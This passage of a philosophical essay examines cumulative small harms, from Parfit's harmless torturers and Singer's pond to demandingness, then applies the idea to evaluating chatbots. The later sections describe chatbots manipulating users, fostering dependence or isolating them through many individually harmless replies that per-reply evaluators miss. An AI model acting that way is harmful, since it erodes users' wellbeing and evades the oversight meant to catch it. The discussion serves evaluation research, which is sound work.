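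Katz makes the related claim that buying a product can contribute to a company's wrongdoing, and so make the buyer complicit, even when so many other people buy it that the purchase makes no difference. But Budolfson argues that a purchase that doesn't affect the company's revenue doesn't benefit the company either. Complicity therefore seems to need the same kind of explanation as helping.

### Ignoring what others might do

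Spiekermann thinks an act in such a series is wrong because the person ignores the risk of causing harm *together with* someone else. Suppose a victim never feels the difference when one more torturer presses his button but always feels it when two more do. Each torturer then belongs to many pairs whose choices would together make a noticeable difference. If the other member of a pair might or might not press, a torturer who presses risks causing harm with that person.

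This depends on the others still having a choice. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, Spiekermann thinks the last one is permitted to press his too. He says the same about someone who pours a pint of water into a flood whose size is already fixed.

To reach these conclusions, Spiekermann has to change what counts as a consequence. As he describes the case, the victim never feels any difference from one more press, however many others press, so the ordinary calculation gives that press an expected harm of zero. Spiekermann acknowledges that he is using a non-standard idea of consequences and has only sketched his solution. In the sketch, he explains why a person should think about what others are likely to do, but not why a harm that two people could cause together should count as an expected effect of one person's act.

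McMahan would also disagree about the last torturer. He imagines someone who knows that each of a thousand people is about to suffer 999 painful insect bites and decides to give each of them an equally painful shock at the same time. He thinks this person acts just as wrongly as one of a thousand torturers. Parfit moved towards the same view in a later printing of his book, where he asked how it could matter whether someone's partners in causing harm were other people or nature.

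McMahan assumes that each shock causes a barely noticeable pain, while Spiekermann assumes that the last press causes none. If tiny steps can make a pain slightly worse, as the evidence about pain descriptions suggests, McMahan's verdict is more convincing. McMahan also thinks it is worse to add a small pain to someone's agony than to cause the same pain to someone who is otherwise comfortable. On his view, the Harmless Torturers therefore act more wrongly than his "Inflictors", who cause the same number of small pains but spread them over a million people.

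### What may people do to stop them?

McMahan is mainly interested in how much force others may use against people who inflict tiny harms. He assumes that someone who tortures a victim for eight hours by himself may be killed if there is no other way to stop him. An Inflictor causes just as much pain in total but causes no victim more than a faint annoyance. McMahan thinks it would be disproportionate to stop her by causing her even a hundred such pains at once.

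How much harm others may inflict on a Harmless Torturer depends on how many of the torturers they can stop. If defenders must kill all thousand or none, McMahan thinks they may kill them all, because that would save a thousand innocent people from agony. If a defender can stop only one, it would be wrong to kill him, since the victims would feel almost no better. Breaking his fingers might be proportionate, but McMahan is unsure even about that.

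Some philosophers told McMahan that no Harmless Torturer may be killed, because each causes only trivial pains. He replies that ordinary torturers could then protect themselves by rewiring their buttons so that each button gave every victim a tiny shock, with the same results for the victims.

But McMahan's own view allows something similar when there is only one victim. Killing a thousand people to spare one person eight hours of agony could mean the loss of 30,000 to 50,000 years of life, which he cannot believe is proportionate. A group could therefore deliberately divide up the torture to avoid lethal defence. This would limit what others may do to stop them, but it would not excuse any of them, and McMahan thinks it might make them more culpable.

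### Slights from many people

Parfit's torturers presumably know that they are contributing to something terrible, but people who make small, prejudiced remarks often don't. Suppose patients keep assuming that a doctor is a nurse because she is a woman. Philosophers and psychologists call slights like this "microaggressions" when they affect members of oppressed groups. Christina Friedlaender argues in *On Microaggressions* (2018) that microaggressions do cumulative harm and that the individuals who commit them can still be responsible. Regina Rini emphasises in *The Ethics of Microaggression* that microaggressions are often ambiguous. The doctor may not be able to tell whether a patient was prejudiced or just confused, and having to wonder again and again is part of the burden.

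Blame for this kind of harm is difficult to divide. Suppose 200 patients make the same mistake over several years. As with the remarks about the partner's cooking, the first bothers her for one minute and each later one for a minute longer than the last. Together, they bother her for 20,100 minutes, or 335 hours. If blame depended on how much each remark bothered her at the time, the last patient would deserve 200 times as much blame as the first for saying the same thing.

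But the first remark bothered her for a minute and made each of the next 199 bother her for a minute longer, so without it she would have had 200 fewer minutes of annoyance. The same is true of every other remark, because each adds its own annoyance and makes any later ones worse. If every patient took responsibility for 200 minutes, they would together answer for 40,000 minutes, almost twice as many as she experienced. Equal shares would be 100.5 minutes each, but removing any one remark would have spared her 200.

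Blame also depends on what someone could reasonably have known. A patient who makes the mistake once, while ill and worried, may deserve hardly any blame, but he has less excuse if he repeats it after a nurse has explained the problem. Spiekermann's idea helps here, because thoughtful people can ask themselves whether others often say the same thing to the doctor. But it would be unfair for her to direct 335 hours' worth of anger at the 200th patient. She can tell him that his remark is part of a pattern without treating him as responsible for all of it.

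### When one agent performs the whole series

A manager who belittles the same employee on each of 250 working days might say that leaving out any one remark would have made no difference. That may be true, but only if he takes the other 249 remarks for granted, and he controls those too. Unlike a factory owner, who has to accept that other factories will pollute, the manager cannot excuse today's remark by predicting that he will make another tomorrow.

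One short drive may have no noticeable effect, but people can also judge a driver's emissions over a whole year, and those may be enough to matter. Spiekermann sets cases like this aside because they are easier to deal with. The remaining difficulty is deciding whether to judge a single act, a plan or a standing policy.

Judging the manager's acts one at a time can still be useful if each is considered in context. On the 200th morning he cannot undo the previous 199 remarks, but another remark adds to the distress of someone he has already hurt. By McMahan's reasoning, this makes it worse than it would have been on the first day. This approach works less well early on, when the employee may have only one tactless comment to complain about.

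If the manager had planned all 250 remarks, the plan would have been wrong from the start, even if he had changed jobs after three days and done little damage. Most people who wear others down this way probably never plan it, but the lack of a plan doesn't excuse them, just as it doesn't excuse the self-torturer who drifts to the highest setting.

It often makes more sense to judge a standing policy, such as a habit or a rule someone has set up, than to judge each act separately. Suppose a café overcharges its regular customers by 20 cents a day because the owner programmed the till that way. The cashier may not know about it. But programming the till was a single act, and if a thousand regulars lose $50 each, it costs them $50,000 altogether. Someone who judged that act by its expected results would easily find the harm, while someone who checked one receipt at a time might not think the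 overcharge worth mentioning.

A policy can still have less effect than its total suggests. Nefsky considers a person who becomes vegetarian and so buys four fewer chickens a month for 60 years, or 2,880 in total. A farm might well respond if it lost 2,880 sales at once, but if it reviews its sales every month, it may never notice four missing ones. The manager's case is different because the employee remembers yesterday's remarks. To know whether a policy does cumulative harm, one has to add up the acts and also ask whether their effects carry over from one act to the next.

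Some series also consist of acts that each do some good. A doctor might renew a prescription for a strong painkiller every month, relieving the patient's pain each time while slightly increasing his risk of addiction. Perhaps no single renewal is clearly wrong, and refusing the first one might have been cruel. But if she only compares him with how he was last month, she may not notice that he is getting worse. She could instead decide at the start to compare him every three months with how he was before treatment. If she never does this, she is at fault for not checking, even if she can defend every prescription she wrote.

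## Do many small costs add up to a limit on what morality can demand?

Reviewing one patient's painkillers every three months takes a doctor a few minutes, and she ought to do it because the effort is tiny compared with the harm she might prevent. The same is true of many other small efforts, and someone who made all of them would have little time or money left. People can therefore ruin themselves in small steps by doing good, much as the self-torturer does for money.

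The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known example in 1972. A man walks past a shallow pond and sees a small child drowning. He can wade in safely, but he will ruin his clothes. Obviously he should save the child, and Singer's explanation is that it is wrong to let something bad happen when you could prevent it without giving up anything nearly as important. He argues that people in rich countries can prevent deaths by giving to aid agencies, so they act wrongly when they spend the money on things they don't need.

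A single rescue is cheap. Suppose it costs a woman $200 in clothes and half an hour of her time, and she takes home $60,000 a year. What she loses depends on how often she passes a drowning child:

| How often | Children saved in a year | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | $200 | 30 minutes |
| Every month | 12 | $2,400 | 6 hours |
| Every week | 52 | $10,400 | 26 hours |
| Every day | 365 | $73,000 | 182.5 hours |

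If she met a child every day, she would have spent her whole year's pay by late October, though no rescue cost more than the first. Singer accepts this implication. *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (Timmerman 2015) quotes a later passage in which Singer imagines a donor who has just saved a child's life with $200. He thinks she shouldn't celebrate with champagne or even a film, because the money could go towards saving another child. She has to keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life, such as an adequate education for her own children.

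Many people think morality can't require this much. The demandingness objection is that a moral theory is mistaken because it requires too much of people. Philosophers have mostly aimed it at consequentialism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that other theories face it too. W. D. Ross, for example, thought people have separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but must otherwise do as much good as they can.

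### Deep demands and broad ones

In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2009) distinguishes the depth of moral demands from their breadth. Demands are deep if they require large sacrifices, and broad if they apply to every part of life, so that even small choices become matters of right and wrong.

Two stories that Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* takes from other writers show how morality can demand a great deal, either all at once or through repeated small costs. In the first, an envelope addressed to a famine charity lies on your desk, and you would do the most good by giving the charity all your money. In the second, you are deciding whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that can use even small sums to help save a child from a crippling illness. Giving one pound costs you little, but the same choice comes up whenever you have a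 pound to spare, and if you always choose the charity, you will end up very poor.

Demands can also be broad without being deep. A rule that fixed which groceries people bought and which way they walked home might not make anyone much poorer or less healthy, but most people would hate living under it. Samuel Scheffler calls this narrowing of options "confinement". Liam Murphy suspects that confinement is bad largely because it reduces well-being, in which case it is not a separate kind of burden. In the pond series, each demand is shallow, but there are so many that together they become deep.

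Scheffler thinks morality permits people to give extra weight to their own interests, but this would not free the woman from having to keep rescuing children. Suppose losing her clothes lowers her well-being by 1 unit, a child loses 10,000 units by drowning, and she may count her own losses 100 times over. Her loss then counts as 100, far less than 10,000, so she still has to save the child. After 300 rescues, her losses count as 30,000, but the children have gained 3 million. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, applying the same ratio to the whole series gives the same answer as applying it to each rescue. In reality, each $200 loss would hurt more as she got poorer, but she would be very poor before one of these losses counted for more than a child's life.

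### Does every rescue count as the first?

Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* describes two ways to decide when a person has done enough, which Brand-Ballard (2005) sets out in a review of the book. Under the iterative approach, she must make each further sacrifice whose own cost is small enough to be required, whatever she gave before. Under the aggregative approach, the total cost of her past sacrifices counts in deciding whether she must make another.

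*Trivial sacrifices, great demands* (Sin, 2010) shows how quickly the iterative approach becomes extreme. If it is wrong not to make an easy rescue, no matter how many rescues someone has already made, then people have to keep making trivial sacrifices until they have none left to make.

This may sound harsh, but Friday's child needs help just as badly as Monday's did, and nobody could expect him to accept going without it just because Monday's child is well. Cullity thinks that adding up past help risks treating all the needy as one person who has already received a fair amount. He considers this a serious argument for the extreme conclusion, which he ultimately rejects.

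Timmerman replies with a case in which there are always more children to save. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will continue until she goes to the bank in person. On her way there she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child whom only she can save. Each rescue takes about five minutes, so in an hour she would save 12 children and lose $2,400. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children will drown. The same situation recurs every day for the rest of her life.

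Under Singer's principle, Lisa has to give up her house, her car and her books, and she can never rebuild her life, because any money she earns could pay for more rescues. Timmerman thinks it is permissible for her to stop saving children in time to go to the theatre at least once in the next 80 years. If he is right, Singer's principle is false, since an evening at the theatre is not nearly as important as a child's life. He believes she has to save a great many children, but he doesn't say how many.

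A consequentialist may reply that Lisa should skip the theatre, and that our feelings about such a bizarre case are unreliable. But Singer was trying to convince people who aren't already consequentialists, and he began with their feelings about a single drowning child. Timmerman argues that if we can't trust our reaction to Lisa, we can't trust our reaction to that child either. This is a good answer to Singer's argument as he presented it, but it doesn't explain why Lisa may stop.

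Forcehimes and Semrau (2019), in *Beneficence*, argue that what a person has done before or will do later can't justify a limit on the duty to help. They can still accept that the past sometimes matters. Lisa may rest her arms for five minutes every hour if that lets her save more children in a day. The dispute is about whether she may stop for her own sake. They also object that some proposed limits are arbitrary, because nothing explains why someone must save, say, 400 children and not 401. But the self-torturer can't explain why he should stop at 300 and not 301 either, and it doesn't follow that he should go to 1,000.

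### Why the total might matter

*Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy* (Nefsky and Tenenbaum 2024) discusses Jordan Thomson's argument that the total sacrifice involved in many rescues can justify refusing some of them, even though each requires little. The same reasoning applies to everyday courtesies. A famous actor should usually agree when a fan asks for a photograph, because it takes a minute. But if 600 people ask her every day, agreeing to them all would take ten hours, and she may surely refuse some of them, even if those requests are no more demanding than the ones she grants.

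This helps answer a question that makes the aggregative approach look heartless: "How can you refuse *me*, when helping me would be so little trouble?" The actor can admit that posing for this photograph would be almost no trouble and still explain that she can't say yes every time. But a fan she refuses loses only a souvenir, so the comparison shows that the total burden of many small requests can justify refusing one, not that it can do so when a child's life is at stake.

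The simplest way to turn the idea into a rule is to set a lifetime limit, after which a person has given enough. But someone who had reached the limit could then refuse to spend $1 to save a drowning child. Theron Pummer's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, avoids this by weakening the duty as sacrifices accumulate. Suppose people normally have to help when the benefit to someone else is at least ten times what they would give up. After a woman has given up a great deal, the figure might rise to 50. She could then refuse to help when the benefit was 30 times what she would give up, but she would still have to spend $1 to save the child.

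The adjustment could also work the other way. Someone who has wrongly refused to help for decades might have to help even when the benefit is only nine times the sacrifice. This would make sense of why some people feel they should "give back" when they retire. But even the most selfish person presumably doesn't have to die to save two strangers.

Murphy suggests a different limit: each person has to do only what her share would be if everyone did theirs. If 500 people could save 1,000 children, each would have to save two. Cullity objects that when 400 of them refuse to help, the other 100 can form a new group and divide the work, which comes to ten children each. Murphy's rule also gives the wrong answer when two people could save someone for $10 each and one refuses, since it doesn't require the other to pay the full $20.

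### Can the extreme demand undermine itself?

Cullity's more ambitious argument tries to reduce the extreme view to absurdity. It starts from the claim that a drowning man's reasons for wanting to live, including his friendships and the projects he cares about, also give other people reasons to save him. But Cullity thinks that if it would be wrong for someone to have a thing, his interest in having it can't require anyone to help him get it, just as nobody has to help a gangster fix a jammed gun.

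Suppose the extreme view is true. Then it is wrong for people to spend much time on their friends and projects when they could be helping the needy, so the drowning man's interest in returning to a life like that can't require anyone to rescue him. But the argument for the extreme view began with the conviction that people must rescue him, partly for the sake of his friendships and projects. The extreme view, if true, would therefore undermine the argument for it.

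Richard Arneson replies that this confuses what is right with what is good. If a man enjoys a holiday he should have given up, the enjoyment is still good for him. A donor who gives $1,000 to much poorer people produces more good than she would by keeping it, even if some of them spend it on themselves when they should have passed it on.

Brand-Ballard makes a similar point with the example of a thief who drops a bag of diamonds in a river. He stole most of the diamonds but owns the rest, and a passer-by can retrieve the whole bag or nothing. The theft may be a decisive reason to leave the bag there, but the thief's interest in his own diamonds is still a reason to retrieve it. Likewise, the drowning man's friendships still give a passer-by a reason to save him, even if he spends too much time on them. Leaving him to drown wouldn't make anyone more generous, so nothing outweighs that reason.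 Brand-Ballard thinks Cullity can show at most that rescuers should favour the more altruistic of two victims when they can't save both.

These replies seem right to methodical defenders of the extreme view, and they are hard to answer. The gangster wants the gun for something wrong in itself, whereas lunch with a friend is at worst a poor use of an hour.

### Is a donation like a rescue?

So far, both sides have treated giving $200 to a charity as morally the same as saving a child from a pond. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the aggregative approach can't succeed while people accept that comparison. Imagine a woman who has given away half her income for years and then passes a drowning child on her way to the theatre. Her past donations don't excuse her from saving the child. If donating and rescuing are morally the same, defenders of the aggregative approach have to explain why those donations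 could excuse her from donating again.

The aggregative approach cannot treat the pond as an exception just because drowning children are rare and appeals from charities are constant. Every appeal is also rare under some description, since no one will ever again have the chance to help with this particular emergency in this particular week. The approach therefore needs some other argument that rescuing the child differs morally from donating. A permission to favour one's own interests needs such an argument too. A woman may spend money on visiting her aunt instead of donating it, but she has to stop for a drowning child even if it means missing her only chance to visit that year.

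Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the difference lies in what each act achieves. If someone gives $100 to Doctors Without Borders after an earthquake, the organisation will probably do much the same as it would have without the money. The gift helps, in Nefsky's sense, but nobody's life is likely to depend on it. They compare it with a crowded beach where many capable people are already trying to save several children. A weak swimmer may stay on the shore if his help clearly wouldn't affect how many survive. But if a charity sent someone a photograph of a baby and truthfully told him that it would let her die unless he paid by Friday, he would have a strong duty to pay, even though the charity would be behaving appallingly.

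Whether ordinary donations have so little effect depends on how organisations respond to changes in income, just as a shopper's expected harm depends on how farms respond to sales. Nefsky and Tenenbaum say there is usually no reason to think a small gift is more likely to save a life than to lead to a death, perhaps by causing a fundraiser to stop early and miss a bigger donor. That seems too pessimistic about a charity that reliably does more when it has more money. Their answer also doesn't apply to Lisa, who does save a child every five minutes. They find it very difficult to say what someone in her position is permitted to do.

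### Costs to helpers and costs to the unhelped

All these attempts to limit the duty start from what the helper would lose. Sobel (2007) questions that starting point in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. People who find consequentialism too demanding think it is too much to require Joe to give up a kidney. But Sally could complain that a theory that lets Joe keep both requires her to accept her own death.

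Suppose Joe would have to lose 20 units of well-being to spare Sally a loss of 100. If the demandingness objection were only about the size of the losses, it would favour Sally. It favours Joe only if a burden that morality requires someone to bear counts for more than one that it allows to fall on someone. Sobel argues that this assumption already contradicts consequentialism, so the objection can't be the basic reason for rejecting the theory.

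Looking at whole lifetimes doesn't change this. Even if consequentialism never lets people take a break from helping, those who go without help usually bear a burden at least as heavy and as constant, because hunger and disease are continuous too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty applies to a particular person, so only the costs to that person bear on how demanding it is. A duty not to kill an innocent person to save your own life is also demanding, although it requires you only to let yourself die. This is a fair account of "demanding", but Sobel could accept it and still ask why demands in that sense matter more than Sally's life. The size of Joe's loss doesn't show that his body and time are his own in a way that limits Sally's claim on them. That may well be true, but someone who wants to protect Joe needs to argue for it.

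### One year or a million minutes

Adding up small costs raises a further problem when they fall on different people. Parfit imagines that we can either give one person an extra year of life or give each of a very large number of others an extra minute. Many people would choose the year because a minute hardly matters to anyone, and some would choose it no matter how many others would get a minute.

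Suppose the community has 1,051,201 members. A year has 525,600 minutes, so one minute for each of the other 1,051,200 people adds up to two years. Now suppose the same choice comes up once for each member. If we choose the year every time, everyone gains one year. If we choose the minutes every time, each person gains a minute on every turn but their own, which adds up to two years. So everyone ends up a year worse off if we always choose the year. With 525,600 others, the two policies would be equally good, and with more than that, the minutes are better.

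On his blog, Richard Yetter Chappell concludes that it is wrong to choose the year even once. He argues that no choice in the series differs morally from any other, and that what happens later can't change whether the first one was right. A reader called Doug objects that giving someone 50 doses of Tylenol in 50 minutes would be wrong, but giving him one would be fine. Chappell answers that the effect of each dose depends on the doses before it, while a year of life for one person is worth the same whoever else has had a turn. Doug agrees about the effects but suggests that the number of repetitions might still affect what is right.

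Repetition matters because it changes how much each person gains. If we choose the minutes once, nobody gains more than a minute, and the two years are only a total across a million people. After a full round, each person has gained two years. Someone who refuses to add up small benefits to different people can therefore condemn the whole series and still choose the year if the choice will never be repeated. But they can't make choosing the year a general policy in a community where such choices keep coming up, so it is a mistake to ignore effects simply because they are small.

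Parfit's example doesn't show that Lisa may stop. In his community, people take turns gaining and losing, and everybody ends up worse off. Lisa is always the one who pays, and the children always gain, so the series does far more good than harm however long it goes on. The example also doesn't show that the first of a manager's 250 belittling remarks is as bad as the rest, because those remarks are more like the doses of Tylenol.

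### Should small harms be added up too?

If a donor may count everything she has already given, it seems fair to let the victim of many small harms count everything she has already suffered. Each total falls within one person's life, so a philosopher who rejects adding up small losses across a million people can still accept both.

Adding up only one side's losses would also give absurd results. Suppose a man practises the drums at home every evening. Each session reduces his neighbour's well-being by 1 unit, and practising elsewhere would reduce his own by 2. Over 30 evenings, she loses 30 units, whereas he would lose 60 by practising elsewhere. Comparing her total of 30 with his 2 for a single evening makes him seem extremely selfish, while comparing his total of 60 with her 1 makes her seem far too fussy. Adding up both sides gives the same ratio as on the first evening, so the totals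 add no new information.

The total becomes informative when one side's losses grow faster than the other's. If each session bothers the neighbour 0.1 units more than the last, she loses 73.5 units over the 30 evenings, which is more than the 60 he would lose by moving. Practising at home made sense on the first evening but not over the whole month. The same could happen to a helper if each rescue left her more exhausted than the one before.

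Adding up a victim's harms or a helper's costs has the awkward consequence that the next person may suffer because of earlier events that weren't their fault. The next child in the pond may die because the rescuer has already helped other children, and the 200th patient who mistakes a doctor for a nurse may meet with anger that the previous 199 provoked. In both cases, the earlier events can change what it is reasonable to expect of the rescuer or the doctor.

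Harming someone is usually worse than failing to help, and this upsets the symmetry, though mostly in the victim's favour. An agent's accumulated costs seem to count for much less when they come from not hurting people. Suppose a manager dislikes an employee and finds it mildly tiring to hold his tongue. After 249 days of restraint, he still has no right to insult the employee, whereas Lisa may have earned an evening at the theatre after 249 rescues.

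Philosophers disagree about whether such costs count against the duty not to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views. Some philosophers think a cost to oneself weighs against every duty but rarely outweighs the duty not to harm. Others think it never weighs against that duty, and a third group thinks it does only in special cases such as self-defence. Kagan challenges the last two groups to explain why a cost that can excuse someone from helping should lose its force against the duty not to harm.

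The first view looks more plausible when the harms are tiny and hard to avoid. Cullity's examples are driving a car whose fumes affect unusually sensitive people, and walking in busy streets that people who hate crowds then have to avoid. Giving up any one of these freedoms would be a small loss and might make a great difference to someone else, but giving up every freedom of this kind would leave people with very little. The losses from not imposing on others add up too, and it is hard to believe that they never matter.

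### Checking every act, or adopting a policy

A duty to check whether each small act belongs to a harmful series would demand little each time, but repetition would make it ruinous. Suppose a person makes 200 minor choices a day that could slightly affect somebody, and spends 30 seconds thinking about each. That takes 100 minutes a day, or about 608 hours a year, which is more than fifteen 40-hour working weeks. The duty would also apply to every remark and errand, however small.

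A duty to adopt good general policies would be much lighter. The same person could spend an hour a month, or 12 hours a year, thinking about the habits that repeatedly affect the same people. Consequentialists often recommend something like this. They distinguish what makes an act right from the best way of deciding what to do, and suggest that people follow simple rules they can keep to.

But the best policy for helping others might still require a great deal, especially if few other people are doing much. And if the facts about each act determine whether it is right, someone who follows a sensible policy will sometimes do wrong without knowing it. This seems tolerable for very small harms. A person can do something slightly wrong without deserving blame for not investigating it.

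Nefsky and Tenenbaum go further and argue that many duties concern what a person does over time. Nobody has to offer a tissue to a particular stranger crying on the subway, but it would be wrong never to do anything of the kind. Parents have to keep their children alive at all times, but they can make them happy through many small acts, none of which is essential. This leaves people free to choose when to help. That freedom doesn't easily extend to harm, since the manager can't satisfy his duty to the employee by being polite to her most of the time.

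A policy that leaves people free on each occasion also makes it easy to put off helping. Douglas Portmore thinks it can be reasonable to relax today instead of volunteering at a food bank, because one could volunteer tomorrow instead. But someone could reason like that every day and never volunteer. Portmore also says that people must make the good of others one of their important ends in the life they actually lead. A woman who means to volunteer on most Saturdays therefore needs to check now and then how often she has done so. If she volunteered on only four Saturdays in the past year, taking another one off is harder to defend than taking the first one off was.

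## Can judging one act at a time detect cumulative harm?

A woman who wonders whether she has skipped too many food bank shifts has to look back over the year, because any single Saturday off seems fine. Testers who judge a chatbot one reply at a time have the same problem, and simple arithmetic shows how they can miss a harmful series.

Suppose a developer scores each reply by how much harm it does, and rejects any reply that scores 1 or more. Suppose also that a user can tolerate a total of 10 a month. Her chatbot gives her two slightly isolating replies a day, each scoring 0.2. Over a 30-day month, all sixty replies pass, but their scores add up to 12, which is more than she can tolerate.

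No limit on single replies, however strict, suits every user, because a user's total also depends on how many replies they get. If every reply has to score below 0.16, sixty replies can't reach 10, but a hundred replies at 0.15 add up to 15. The same limit also blocks a 0.2 reply to someone who gets only five a month and would end up at 1.

### Three evaluators

Suppose Ben gets a certain reassuring reply twice a month, and Ana gets the identical reply sixty times a month. If each reply does 0.2 units of harm, the monthly total is 0.4 for Ben and 12 for Ana. An evaluator who sees only the reply has to give the same verdict for both users, however skilled the evaluator is, because nothing in the reply distinguishes Ana from Ben.

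An evaluator who can also read each user's conversation history can see patterns that a single conversation doesn't show. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A single mention could mean many things, but a trend over many sessions gives a fuller picture of the risk. They also point out that persuasion is harder to detect when it is spread across sessions.

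Even reading every conversation may not be enough to detect cumulative harm, because the harm can happen outside the transcripts. Two women could each describe a quarrel with her sister to a sympathetic chatbot every evening and produce identical transcripts. One gradually stops calling her sister, while the other uses the conversations to calm down and calls more often. If neither mentions the calls, an evaluator can't tell the two cases apart.

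Software might pick up subtler signs in how the women write, though it can't detect a change that leaves no trace in the text. Mitchell and colleagues discuss programs that estimate a person's psychological state from her language, but warn that without proper validation these programs give only weak approximations.

Someone who studied the women themselves would soon learn about the calls but might not know what caused the change. A woman whose friends have moved away can become as isolated as one whose chatbot has replaced them. So he would need to know how much each woman used the chatbot and how similar people fared without it. He might also find the harm only after it had happened, whereas someone reading replies can stop a bad one before it reaches anyone.

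### Is the problem only a lack of information?

A defender of act-level evaluation can reply that the developer used the wrong limit. If she knows that a user will get sixty of these replies and can tolerate a total of 10, the limit for each reply should be a sixtieth of that, or about 0.167. A reply that scores 0.2 exceeds this limit. On this view, judging single acts works well if the evaluator knows enough about their effects.

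Parfit came to hold a related view. He had argued that people make a mistake if they ignore the effects of what they do together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft defending act consequentialism, he decided that he had been wrong and that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

However, an act's share of a total is not always the difference it makes. Suppose reassuring replies do no harm until a user has had fifty in a month, at which point she falls out with her sister, a harm scored as 12. If she gets sixty, removing any one reply changes nothing, so each makes a difference of 0. Assigning each reply 0.2 gives the right total, but it wrongly implies that the developer could reduce the harm by removing one reply.

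Uncertainty about the other replies lets us detect the harm by judging one reply, as it did with Kagan's chickens. If the user is equally likely to get any number of other replies from 0 to 99, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the number is exactly 49, in which case one more reply triggers the harm of 12, so its expected harm is 12/100 = 0.12. But the developer controls all the replies and doesn't have to treat the others as a matter of luck. She can evaluate the series by comparing a policy that produces sixty replies with one that produces forty.

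The effect of one reply can also depend on another. Suppose a chatbot can either comfort or challenge a user on Monday, and again on Tuesday. Two comforting replies make her complacent and two challenging ones upset her, but one of each helps her, in either order. Could a developer score each reply separately so that both mixed pairs score higher than both matching pairs?

A judge who scores each day's act separately and adds the scores can't rate both mixed pairs above both matching pairs. Let Monday's scores for comfort and challenge be C₁ and H₁, and Tuesday's be C₂ and H₂. The mixed pairs score C₁ + H₂ and H₁ + C₂, and the matching pairs score C₁ + C₂ and H₁ + H₂. If both mixed pairs scored higher than both matching pairs, their sum would also be higher, but both sums equal C₁ + C₂ + H₁ + H₂.

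Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a case with this structure to show a limit of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward for each step. They prove that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current situation and action can separate good behaviour from bad. They also generated random tasks in small artificial environments, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any such reward.

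The developer could let Tuesday's score depend on what happened on Monday. But even with only two kinds of reply, there are 2⁶⁰ possible histories of sixty replies, more than a billion billion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for a program to learn rewards based on whole histories. In practice the developer would need a summary of the history, such as how many comforting replies the user has had in a row.

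The defender is right that someone who knew the whole history, the replies still to come and their effects on the user could judge each reply correctly. But that person would be judging each reply as part of a series, which is already a kind of sequence-level evaluation. Someone who sees only one reply can't judge it this way, whatever scoring rule they use.

Tenenbaum's view in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023) suggests that the problem is more than missing information. He thinks someone who keeps listening to the radio for one more millisecond, and never finishes baking a cake, goes wrong in the same way as the self-torturer. Both go wrong over the whole period but not at any moment.

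A chatbot's developer could face a similar problem if she has a duty to make sure the chatbot suggests ringing the sister on some evenings, but on no evening in particular. A reviewer who found no such suggestion in the transcript for 14 March would have found nothing wrong. Elson's objection about the self-torturer applies here too, since one of the omissions may have been a mistake even if nobody can tell which. Either way, the reviewer would have to read the other transcripts.

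### Harms that develop through interaction

Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "interaction harms" for problems that develop through repeated use, such as being manipulated by a system, relying too much on its judgement, or forming an inappropriate bond with it.

Sixty replies at 0.2 are what they call a compositional pattern. A developer can measure how often a chatbot gives such replies by sampling single answers, but the sample won't show how many each user gets or how they affect that user. An emergent behaviour appears only later in a conversation, so even a million opening replies may contain no example of it. It can also appear without anyone trying to provoke the chatbot. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that models can do well on safety benchmarks and still fail in ordinary conversations with several turns.

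Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. They had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply.

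This is a good reason to run longer tests, but weaker evidence that the behaviours build up. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply, about 76% of its first appearances in five-turn conversations would come after the first turn. The same researchers also found that a human-like reply was more likely in the turn after another one. That fits the idea that the behaviour reinforces itself, although some topics may invite more of it throughout.

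Even a complete record of a chatbot's behaviour doesn't show how it affected users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an evaluator can identify manipulative language without learning whether it changed anyone's decision, or classify a reply as friendly without learning whether it made the user dependent. They want researchers to measure changes in what users believe, feel and do, and trace those changes to particular chatbot behaviours.

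That is slow and expensive, so they suggest reusing the results. Once experiments on people have established a behaviour's effect, developers can test new models for the behaviour alone. The study of human-like behaviours shows how this might work. Its researchers asked 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of a chatbot. On a five-point scale of how human-like the chatbot seemed, people rated the version with more of these behaviours 4 and the other 3.25. Automated counts of the behaviours can therefore help predict how human a chatbot will seem.

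They can't yet predict whether it will isolate anyone, because the experiment didn't measure that and each person had only one short conversation. A test of this kind is only as reliable as the experiment behind it. Mitchell and colleagues describe longer trials, lasting three to twelve weeks, and other researchers simulate long series of conversations.

If a trial established that each reply of a certain kind does 0.2 units of harm, a developer could estimate the total harm to a user from how often the chatbot gives such replies and how much she uses it. This is the defender's method, with research supplying the missing information. The estimate could still be wrong for people who use the chatbot more than anyone in the trial did, because the sixtieth reply might affect them differently from the tenth.

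### A budget for privacy

Privacy researchers keep running totals of privacy loss, because pieces of information that reveal nothing separately can expose someone when combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who can see how many of its staff are receiving pre-natal care. The number doesn't identify anyone, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer may guess that she is pregnant.

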